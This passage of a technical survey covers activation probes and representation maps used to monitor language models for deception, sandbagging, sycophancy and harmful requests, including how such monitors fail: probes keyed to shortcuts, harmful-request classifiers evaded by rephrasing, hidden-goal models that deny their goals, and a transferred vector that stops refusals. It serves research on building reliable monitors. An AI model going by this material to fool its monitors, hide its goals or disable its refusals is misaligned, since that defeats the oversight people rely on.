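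A separate compliance test reverses the usual link between honesty and obedience. It gives the model a sum and asks for the answer in square brackets, then presents a correct answer in the wrong brackets and an incorrect answer in the right ones. The table gives AUROCs for some of the linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank true answers as less truthful than false ones.

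| Training data | Character's answer vs. assistant's | Both after the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest chat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
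| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first five probes probably rely partly on whether the reply complies with an instruction. Even the largest training set did not prevent this, because a larger dataset doesn't separate two concepts that always occur together in it. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, in the last row, is also a logistic regression on a single activation, but its training data include questions that the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly, so the compliant answer is false. This training makes the probe's perfect score on the compliance test unsurprising, but it doesn't explain the result with the character prompts as easily.

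That probe may still rely on a shortcut nobody has tested for. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the study's tests for shortcuts, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The labels also depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, so a probe that follows the character's beliefs is marked wrong. This definition suits a team worried about users receiving falsehoods, but may not suit one looking for deceptive intent.

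A readout may also fail because it was trained on text that the monitored model did not write. Researchers call such text off-policy and the model's own text on-policy. Kirch and colleagues compared the two for eight behaviours and found that the effect varied with the behaviour, but that a change of domain lowered performance more. The drop from a change of domain was largest for deception. They also found that off-policy examples from the domain where the readout will be used are better training data than on-policy examples from a different domain.

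### When the text gives the answer away

A probe can also score well because the behaviour is visible in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests this for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When the researchers removed tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered text. A language model reading the transcript could have detected much of what the probes detected in the unfiltered text, so we can learn little from those scores about the value of reading activations.

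*Telling FIBS* found more encouraging results for false statements. It trains probes mostly on contextual falsehoods, which contradict something stated earlier in the transcript, and tests them on introspective falsehoods, where the same words can be a lie from one model and honest from another. Some of these tests used eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A probe had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from its honest denial of another model's goal. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models sometimes answer falsely, all four probe designs, including the linear one, reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

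The information in these cases can't come from the words alone, but a probe may still add little to asking the model. On the eight fine-tuned models, the most complex probe design had a median AUROC of 0.908. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to admitting and denying the falsehood gave 0.913.

In two of the hidden-goal tests, the probe's performance also depended on context. One model had learned to steer customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when its system prompt identified them as business users. The probe's AUROC on the model's denials was 0.997 with a business-user prompt and 0.75 with a free-tier prompt. The model may not represent the goal as its own under the free-tier prompt, so an auditor who tests only one kind of prompt could miss it. Another model had learned to underperform at maths. The probe's AUROC on its denials was only 0.63, but rose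 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the underperformance. The researchers argue that the model didn't believe it had the goal until it saw the example. The AUROC could also have risen because probes do better when the text contains evidence.

The most severe failures come from probes for harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the last token's activation in seven models to distinguish ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset from one of two sets of harmful prompts. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests they had not been trained on, they caught between 0% and 43%.

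The probe missed nearly all the attacks but correctly passed most harmless prompts, which would not usually happen if it had learned nothing relevant. A likely explanation is that both harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, whereas Alpaca and the unfamiliar attacks consist mostly of commands. The probe could then separate its training data by grammar and classify the new attacks as harmless instructions. Part of the failure could come from a misplaced threshold, because each new test set contains only one class and Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold.

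Their next experiment shows more clearly what the classifiers respond to. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the classifiers classified 83% to 100% of the prompts as harmless. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

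Three of the models identified at least 96.5% of the harmful requests when Wang and colleagues asked them to classify the text. These models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probe had easier ways to separate the two classes in its training data. The training sets contained no harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, so this result is strong evidence against that way of collecting data but weaker evidence against probing in general.

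### Whether a different architecture transfers better

Wang and colleagues also tried an MLP with 100 hidden units. Like the linear classifiers, it was 99% accurate on familiar data and about 23% to 30% accurate on the altered requests. It did a little better on the rephrased requests, at 90.2% compared with 82.7% for the linear support vector machine used in the main experiments, but it still depended on phrasing.

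*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* allows a cleaner comparison because it varied one thing at a time. It trained probes on textbook-style medical questions and answers. The linear probe's AUROC fell by 0.03 on average when the medical specialty changed, by about 0.10 when the questions were rewritten as patient messages, clinical notes or casual posts, and by 0.12 or 0.21 on other exam collections. When both probes used the layer that worked best for textbook questions, an MLP's AUROC was 0.037 higher on average than the linear probe's. Even if all of that gain carried over to a new exam collection, it would offset less than a third of the 0.12 loss.

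The difference of means beat logistic regression by 0.070 on clinical notes, the hardest style. The researchers attribute this to logistic regression's ridge penalty, which they say fits the textbook style too closely. A penalty that was too weak seems a likelier cause, because logistic regression approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows. Training on a mixture of all four styles recovered 0.061 of the loss from the change in style, more than the MLP's average gain.

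*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trained hallucination probes on English or Hindi and tested them on Hinglish, which mixes the two. MLP probes rarely improved much on linear ones and did far worse in several settings where one class had few examples. Training on Hindi instead of English helped more reliably, improving the linear probes in all six combinations of model and token position.

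In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Each probe had 1,800 training examples, drawn from the test dataset, a mixture of other datasets, or different tasks. They scored the probes by prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well a probe's ranking of answers lets a user discard the worst ones first. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

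The best of the published probes was a plain MLP that reads the average activation of the answer at a middle layer. For short answers by Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 after training on a mixture that left out the test dataset, and 0.35 after training only on other tasks. The probability that Llama assigned to its answer, which requires no probe training, scored 0.57. For longer answers, the MLP fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.12 or less in every unfamiliar setting.

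Adding or removing hidden layers, or switching to a small transformer, changed performance on familiar data but made little difference when the test dataset was left out of training. In that case, all the neural designs scored within 0.07 of one another. Linear probes trained by gradient descent were about as robust as the neural designs, but those fitted in one step with a closed-form solution were less robust. This may be partly because closed-form fits can put more weight on directions with little variance, which gradient descent learns slowly. There must be another cause too, because the closed-form probe also did worse after PCA had removed those directions. Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, so this result mainly matters for probes fitted by least squares, with or without a ridge penalty.

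Other choices mattered more than architecture, but their effects were small on familiar data. On average over two models, reading the last layer instead of a middle one lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.52 on familiar data and from 0.27 to 0.06 on unfamiliar data. Reading only the answer's last token instead of averaging over the answer changed the score by 0.01 on familiar data and by 0.07 on unfamiliar data. Training the middle-layer probe on four times as many examples raised its score on unfamiliar data only slightly.

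Combining more tokens and layers does sometimes help. In *Telling FIBS*, a hint led models to change a multiple-choice answer that they gave ten times out of ten without it. The two designs that combine many tokens and layers were consistently better at detecting these changed answers than both the linear and the MLP ensembles.

Goodfire's results suggest that re-expressing the activations before training a readout can help too. The company had to find names, addresses and other personal details in messages to an AI agent, but for privacy reasons it could train only on synthetic messages. It compared readouts of Llama 3.1 8B's activations with readouts of features from a sparse autoencoder, which had learned 32,768 features without labels for personal data. The autoencoder version held up much better on real messages, and Rakuten deployed it.

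This contrasts with the mostly negative results on sparse autoencoders described earlier. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including a larger shift between training and test data, a smaller dictionary, the need to label individual tokens, and the large share of Japanese text. On English text from the training distribution, the autoencoder gave no advantage. The comparison does not test linear against neural readouts, because the best classifier was a random forest for the autoencoder features and XGBoost for the raw activations. A fine-tuned language model smaller than Llama matched the deployed probe on one measure of recall and beat it on another.

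The idea that a simpler readout may transfer better predates safety probes. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues compared training a linear classifier on a fixed image network with fine-tuning the whole network. Over ten pairs of datasets, fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate on images like the training data but 7 points less accurate on images unlike it. Fine-tuning had adapted the network's features to the training images but left its response to other kinds of image largely unchanged. Training the linear classifier first and then fine-tuning did better than either method alone. These results support leaving the monitored model's features unchanged. Linear and MLP probes both do this, so the study isn't evidence for choosing one over the other.

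### A procedure for testing transfer

A random split of the labels can't reveal these failures, because every shortcut in the training part is also present in the test part. A better procedure is as follows:

1. **Hold out whole domains.** Divide the examples by source, task, language or the model that wrote them, then train on all domains but one and test on the remaining one. Repeat this for every domain. Choose the layer, pooling rule and penalty by their average result on the omitted domains, and keep at least one further domain untouched for the final test. Report the worst domain as well as the mean.
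2. **Add matched hard negatives.** For each harmful example, write a harmless one with the same topic, format and vocabulary. Add harmful examples that lack the usual warning words, and cases where obeying the prompt and telling the truth conflict.
3. **Train a text-only baseline.** Fit a classifier to word counts on exactly the same splits, and compare it with the probe on the omitted domains.
4. **Add a few labels from deployment.** Continue training the probe on them and test it on other deployment examples.

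A modest number of counterexamples in the training data can reduce a probe's reliance on a shortcut. In the two-feature example, suppose the builder fits the probe by least squares and reverses the shortcut in some of the training examples. With none reversed, the shortcut has four times the weight of the genuine feature, and AUROC on data where the shortcut is always reversed is 0.03. With 10% reversed, the shortcut has 1.3 times the weight and AUROC is 0.36. With 25% reversed, it has half the weight and AUROC is 0.75. With 50% reversed, its weight is zero and AUROC is 0.92. The builder has to know which shortcut to reverse, though, and reading the held-out examples that the probe gets wrong is a good way to find candidates.

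Comparing the baseline and the probe only on data like their training data would be misleading. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a simple classifier based on word sequences was 84% to 100% accurate on such data, nearly as good as the probes. Surface features easily separated those datasets, but these results don't show how either method would handle new ones.

McKenzie and colleagues compared their attention probe with a baseline classifier based on word frequencies, using six external datasets that included medical records, multi-turn chats and tool use. The probe clearly beat the baseline. Two of the datasets had played no part in development. On one, a collection of adversarial prompts in several languages, the probe beat every language-model classifier except the largest. On the other, about mental health, it did worse than all of those classifiers, a failure that an average over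 datasets would have hidden.

McKenzie and colleagues' probe, first trained on synthetic data, improved significantly with as few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting, half of them high-stakes. They continued training the probe on the target examples for 20 passes, which worked slightly better than mixing the two kinds of data from the start. With enough target examples, the probe outperformed the best prompted language model in the comparison. The synthetic data helped less as the number of target examples grew, but it was still useful with 256.

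Collecting even 32 labels may be difficult if high-stakes conversations are rare. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, a reviewer would have to read about 16,000 random conversations to find 16 positive examples. Reviewing only the conversations that the probe scores highly is much faster, but the new labels would then leave out the cases the probe misses. A builder can avoid this by drawing some of the review sample at random and some from conversations flagged by a different monitor, such as a language model that reads the text.

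## Mapping one representation space onto another

A representation map can transfer a probe from one model to another. A developer could then use another team's probe without receiving the labelled transcripts it was trained on, which may be private or hazardous. The same map can transfer a steering vector, which is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers also use representation maps to test whether a network carries out a hypothesised algorithm.

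### Fitting an affine map

To fit a map from model A to model B, the builder runs both models on the same texts and stores a pair of activations, h_A and h_B, for each text. An affine map predicts one from the other with a matrix M and an offset b:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Let X_A and X_B hold the activations, one row per text, after subtracting each model's mean activation, h̄_A or h̄_B. With a penalty α on the squared entries of M, ridge regression gives

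M = X_Bᵀ X_A (X_Aᵀ X_A + αI)⁻¹

b = h̄_B − M h̄_A

Two common restrictions reduce the number of free parameters in M. These are the counts when both models have d = 4,096:

| Map | Restriction on M | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full | none | 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million |
| Rotation | preserves all lengths and angles | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 ≈ 8.4 million |
| Rank 64 | output depends on only 64 weighted sums of the input | 2 × 4,096 × 64 ≈ 0.52 million |

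The full map has 16 times as many parameters as the MLP probe described earlier, but it needs far fewer texts than that suggests. The squared error is a sum over B's 4,096 entries, and each row of M affects only one of them. Fitting the map is therefore the same as fitting 4,096 separate regressions, each with 4,096 coefficients and a constant. Without the penalty, each regression could fit its training data exactly if there were fewer than about 4,000 texts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used 12,800 texts, or about three for each coefficient in a regression, although half of them were the first halves of the other texts.

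The maps can be fitted on unlabelled text, such as any sentence from Wikipedia. Each sentence provides a target for all 4,096 regressions, whereas a yes-or-no concept label provides at most one bit. Fitting the maps also takes little computation. For a pair of small models, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, estimate that it takes about 1% of the computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder on the larger model, once the activations are stored.

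A drawback of fitting the map on neutral text is that the penalty shrinks the map along directions that vary little in that text. Along a direction with variance s, the share that remains is s/(s + λ), as in the formula for effective parameters, where λ is α divided by the number of texts. Suppose a steering vector has two equal parts, along directions with variances 10 and 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the map keeps 99% of the first part and 9% of the second. If deception rarely comes up in the neutral text, the map may remove most of the part of the vector that matters.

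### Why a probe and a steering vector transfer differently

Adding a steering vector δ to h_A changes the predicted h_B from M h_A + b to M(h_A + δ) + b. The offset b cancels in the difference, so the steering vector for model B is Mδ.

A probe turns an activation into a score, so using it on model B requires a map from B's activations back to A's. Let h_A ≈ N h_B + c be that map, fitted separately. Then

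w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The probe's weights for model B are therefore Nᵀw, where N is the reverse map. The constant w·c shifts every score equally, so it leaves AUROC unchanged.

Steering vectors and probes can need different rules when they are mapped from one model to another. Suppose model A stores two features as (a₁, a₂) and model B stores the same features as (10a₁, a₂). A steering vector (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B, but a probe that computes a₁ + a₂ needs the weights (0.1, 1) in B. If the builder used (10, 1) as the probe, its score would be 100a₁ + a₂, and the second feature would have almost no effect. For a rotation, the transpose of the reverse map is the forward map, so steering vectors and probes can be mapped the same way.

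The mistake can be just as damaging in real models. When Sadeghi and Becker used the forward map to transfer probes into Gemma, the probes' above-chance AUROC was between −10% and 17% of that of Gemma's own probes. When they used the transpose of the reverse map, it was 86% to 91%.

### Transfer between model families

Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions for the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, testing all six ordered pairs. They compared each transferred direction with one computed from labels on the target model. Across the 12 cases, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the amount by which the target probe's AUROC exceeded 0.5. For steering, they transferred the difference of means and allowed every vector the same side effect on neutral text. The transferred vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the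 target's own difference of means. In 11 of the 12 cases, this percentage was lower than the probe's.

The evidence that probes transfer well is stronger than the evidence that steering vectors transfer worse. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe near that limit can lose a third of its separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation and, by that measure, were ahead of steering in only 9 cases. The maps may also cause part of the steering loss, since they explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about the two concepts. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

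A rotation fitted on the same neutral text has roughly half the parameters of the full map and transferred probes about as well in 10 of the 12 cases. It did clearly worse only for sentiment probes transferred to Gemma, where it kept 57% and 76%, while the full map kept 86% and 91%. Sadeghi and Becker did not try steering with the rotation.

They also found that the best probe and the best steering vector differ within a single model. For truthfulness, the direction that best separated true from false answers shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. In Gemma, the difference of means had an AUROC of only 0.60 as a probe but still steered the model. A builder who needs to both probe and steer the target model should therefore transfer two directions, using a separate rule for each.

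### Transfer within one family, and neural maps

Models from the same family share a tokenizer and much of their training data, which should make transfer easier. Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty if one failed to undo the other. To test the maps, they ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activations into the other model and ran its later layers. The error in predicting the next token was 8% to 17% higher than the smaller model's own when they mapped from larger to smaller, and 11% to 39% higher than the larger model's own when they mapped from smaller to larger.

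The difference in dimension is one likely reason for the gap. Activations have 2,304 entries in Gemma-2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2 9B. An affine map from the smaller model to the larger one can reach at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions, however many texts it is fitted on.

Averaged over eight classification tasks, linear probes trained on Pythia-70M were about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia-160M as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M. Probes that used a few sparse autoencoder features did poorly on the code and language tasks until Chen and colleagues retrained them on the larger model.

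How well steering vectors transferred depended on the behaviour. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make the small Gemma-2 model respond in a given language, then mapped them to the larger one. The mapped German vector produced German in 83% of responses, compared with 85% for the larger model's own German vector. The mapped Greek vector produced Greek in 4% of responses, compared with 87% for the larger model's own. Languages that were common in the text used to fit the map tended to transfer better, as we would expect if the map is least accurate along directions that rarely vary. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred weakly. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the fitting text lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

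In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that an affine map relates the activations of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They tested this on the same two sizes of Gemma-2, fitting the maps for the base models on ten million tokens of general text. A vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests worked about as well after transfer as one computed on the target model, though each measurement averages only 15 responses. Transferred vectors and those computed on the target model also had highly correlated effects on most of the multiple-choice tests of behaviour.

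Their method adds the map's offset to the transferred steering vector, which is questionable because the offset cancels when the vector is a difference between activations. A zero vector, which should do nothing, would become a steering vector equal to the offset. The good results suggest that this did little harm in their tests, but it could do more in a model pair with a large offset.

Direct comparisons with neural maps are rare. Bello and colleagues describe concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues, who mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to transfer steering vectors and reported mixed or negative results for affine maps. Oozeer and colleagues fitted their maps on the data they had used to derive the vectors, while Bello and colleagues used general text, so the results don't show whether a neural map is better under equal conditions. In a small test by Bello and colleagues, steering towards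 capital letters, French and talk of dogs worked better when they mapped sparse autoencoder features, which a nonlinear encoder computes, than when they mapped the activations themselves. Some nonlinearity may therefore help, but the test covered only three behaviours.

A neural map f also leaves a steering vector δ without a single counterpart in the other model, because the change f(h + δ) − f(h) depends on the activation h. A linear probe carried over by a neural map becomes a neural probe, so it is as difficult to test on unfamiliar data as other neural probes.

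### Matching activations to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for judging whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and assigns part of the network's activations to each one. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network have the same effect on the output.

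Take two-digit addition, where a natural hypothesis is that the model computes whether to carry a one. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a base such as 27 + 64 and a source such as 18 + 11:

1. Run the network on both inputs and store the activations at one layer.
2. Apply an invertible function φ, called the alignment map, to both activations.
3. In the base's result, replace the coordinates assigned to the carry with those from the source.
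4. Apply φ⁻¹ and let the network finish its computation.

The base has a carry and the source doesn't, so the algorithm predicts that the answer will drop from 91 to 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which trains φ to make these outputs match while the network stays fixed. They restricted φ to rotations.

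Labels are no longer scarce here, because the algorithm gives the correct output for any pair of inputs, and 1,000 inputs make about a million ordered pairs. A researcher could easily train a large neural alignment map, but its success would be hard to interpret.

### A neural map can align a network with an algorithm it does not run

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has an activation that produces it. The map can then act as a lookup table, because each activation identifies its input and therefore the variable's value. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return any activation that produces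 the required output.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also aligned a hypothesised algorithm with networks that could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then have Kristi give something to someone. The correct completion in this example is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, for whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest ever learn the task. With a neural alignment map, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect on models of every size with random weights.

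Linear maps were more informative than neural ones. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear maps' accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and came close to perfect only at the end. An eight-layer neural map was nearly perfect throughout, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000.

Restricting φ to linear maps assumes that the network stores the variables linearly, but without the restriction almost anything can pass the test. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps recovered the intermediate variables in the early layers but mostly failed to in the third, while neural maps recovered them in every layer. The network may have stored the variables nonlinearly in the third layer, or the neural map may have computed them itself, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. Control tasks address the same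 problem for probes.

The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Real neural maps also have limited capacity. One algorithm in the comparison task copies the first input into a variable. For that algorithm, the neural map stayed near 50% accuracy, even though further tests suggested that the activations contained the input.

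### Linear maps can find spurious pathways too

Restricting φ to linear maps doesn't remove the problem entirely. If φ multiplies the activation by an invertible matrix Φ and the researcher swaps only the first coordinate, the intervention produces

h_new = h_base + [r·(h_source − h_base)] c

where r is the first row of Φ and c is the first column of Φ⁻¹. The variable's value comes from the direction r, and the change to the activation goes along the direction c. Invertibility requires r·c = 1, but otherwise the two can point in very different directions. In a rotation they are identical.

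Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is +1 if a sentence's subject is a woman and −1 if it is a man, and the network never uses it to choose the verb. The second controls the verb, which is plural if the entry is positive. All the subjects are singular, so the second entry is always −2. With r = (1, 0) and c = (1, 3), swapping a woman's value into a sentence about a man gives

(−1, −2) + 2 × (1, 3) = (1, 4)

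and the verb becomes plural. The intervention makes it look as if the network derives the verb's number from the subject's gender. A rotation could raise the second entry by at most 1, to −1, so the verb would stay singular. But if that entry had started at −0.5, a rotation would also have been enough.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, define a parasite feature as a variable that an alignment map builds from two causally unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. They proved that an invertible linear map can create such a feature whenever the inputs are separated cleanly enough, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions. Such pairs of directions are probably common, since Sadeghi and Becker's results show that the directions that separate inputs well are often different from those that steer well.

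Sutter, Yao and colleagues then looked for parasite features with a map made of a rotation and a 2 × 2 matrix, which adds only four numbers and acts on two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1-8B, it made a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) control whether the model called the sentence positive or negative. Swapping the topic in held-out sentences multiplied the odds of the intended label over the other by 37 on average.

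Nobody would propose those algorithms seriously, but the carry in addition is a plausible hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B solves two-digit additions with 99.1% accuracy. Rotations had failed to locate a carry variable in it, and the slightly freer map succeeded. Three checks suggest that this success was spurious:

- Removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
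- The same kind of map could make the carry add or subtract any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy.
- Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, which the model really does compute, the two directions could be aligned.

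The ablation is the weakest of these checks, since other parts of a network can compensate for what was removed. The arithmetic check is the most convincing, because a model can't plausibly have a separate mechanism for carrying a seven. Llama may still store a carry variable nonlinearly.

### Choosing a map for the purpose

Neuroscientists also choose between linear and nonlinear maps when they relate features of a stimulus, or the activations of an artificial network, to brain recordings. Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, argue that this choice should depend on the research goal. They consider predictive accuracy, interpretability and biological plausibility, and conclude that neither kind of map is consistently the better choice for any of these goals. They recommend reporting how complex a map is, not only whether it is linear.

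When the goal is transfer, the map only has to work on the target model. A linear map is the safer choice if the builder has several times as many text pairs as dimensions and the texts cover the concept. It also yields a fixed probe or steering vector that the builder can test directly. With fewer pairs than dimensions, a full linear map has too many free parameters, and restricting it to a rotation or a low rank, or penalizing it more strongly, should help. But a low-rank map can discard a rare concept, so the builder should check it on texts that express the concept. If it predicts activations on those texts poorly, the simplest remedy is to add more of them to the fitting data, which requires no labels. The linear map is too simple if a neural map trained on the same pairs then predicts held-out activations much better and also transfers the probe better.

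Anyone who has the original labelled texts can often run them through the new model and retrain the probe instead of using a map. This doesn't work if the labels describe the old model's own behaviour, such as whether it believed what it wrote.

When the goal is to explain the network, a rotation is the best starting point because it has the least freedom to combine unrelated directions. If the rotation fails, the hypothesis may still be right, since some networks store variables in circles or in layers of different scale that a rotation can't separate. The researcher can then try a freer map, but should also test it on a network with random weights and on an absurd version of the algorithm. If the map aligns those equally well, its success with the plausible algorithm is not evidence that the network runs that algorithm.

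## Inspecting a readout and setting its alarm threshold

Tests on unfamiliar data can show that a readout fails, but often not why, and no test set covers every input a monitor will receive. A safety team may therefore want to inspect the readout itself before relying on it. Linear readouts can be easier to inspect, and many builders prefer them for that reason, but reading meaning into individual weights can lead to serious mistakes.

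### What a linear form makes easy to check

A linear readout's score is a sum in which each entry of the activation contributes exactly wᵢxᵢ. As Sadeghi and Becker describe, the activation at a layer is itself the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. A reviewer can therefore take the dot product of w with each block's output to see which blocks produced most of the score. An MLP probe's score can't be split this way, because ReLU(a + c) generally differs from ReLU(a) + ReLU(c), but a polynomial probe's score can be split similarly into a larger number of terms.

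A linear readout also has a single direction, so the reviewer can compare readouts trained on different samples by taking the cosine between their directions. Comparing the weights of two MLPs is much less useful, since they can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Comparing scores on the same texts works for both linear and MLP readouts, and is often the better test even for linear ones, because very different directions can detect the same thing. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, built two directions about 83 degrees apart that both separate questions about real entities from questions about invented ones almost perfectly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, similarly trained steering vectors with seven types of prompt and got distinct directions that worked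 about equally well.

With any readout, a reviewer can read the texts with the highest and lowest scores. If the monitor averages token scores, the reviewer can also see each token's score. Bajwa and Poesio built an interface that colours tokens by score. In a reply that flatters a user who wants to quit their job, the sycophancy score is concentrated on the words "Yes, of course".

Finally, the reviewer can add w to the model's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. An MLP has no single direction to add, since the direction that raises its score fastest depends on the activation.

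### Large weights on irrelevant inputs

An entry can contribute a lot to the score without having anything to do with the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two channels of a brain recording. The first contains a signal s and some noise n, and the second contains only the noise:

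x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. The second channel contains no signal, but it gets as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the noise. A surgeon who used these weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

Haufe and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs. For a readout with one score, the corrected weights are

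a = Σw / (variance of the score)

Suppose s has variance 1, n has variance 25, and the two are uncorrelated. The first row of Σ is then (26, 25) and the second is (25, 25), so

Σw = (26 − 25, 25 − 25) = (1, 0)

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one input and the score. The score has variance 1, so a is also (1, 0), which correctly gives the second channel a value of zero.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels. The weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. A ridge penalty raised this to 0.76, and the correction raised it to at least 0.96 with or without a penalty. Across datasets, all the classifiers consistently put large weights on a region with no signal, so finding the same weights in several training samples does not prove that they mark the concept.

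Applying the correction to linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that adjusts the difference of means for the covariance within the classes, recovers the difference of means. A reviewer who wants to know how activations change with the concept can therefore look at the difference of means, even if the deployed probe is a logistic regression.

The original weights are still useful for finding out what the probe relies on. In the earlier example, the deception probe had a weight of 2 on a genuine feature and 8 on a shortcut. The correction gives both features the same value because they differ equally between the classes, so only the original weights show that the probe relies mainly on the shortcut.

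The covariance between each activation entry and the score is just as easy to compute for an MLP, so this kind of inspection doesn't require a linear readout.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found the same split in image networks in *Navigating Neural Space*. They inserted known concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, a linear classifier separated the images better, but the difference of means matched the true direction of change better. For the timestamp, the neurons with the largest classifier weights responded to unrelated features. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the difference of means, because the "true" direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept.

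### Whether linear means interpretable

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that people should build interpretable models from the start instead of training a black box and explaining it afterwards. Such an explanation is a second model that approximates the black box. If it matched exactly, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees only 90% of the time, it is wrong about the black box the other 10%.

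An explanation can also match a model's predictions while using different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may depend only on inputs such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Rudin adds that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

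Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved performance significantly. This part of the argument applies well to probes, because a builder who understands a probe's false alarms can collect better training data.

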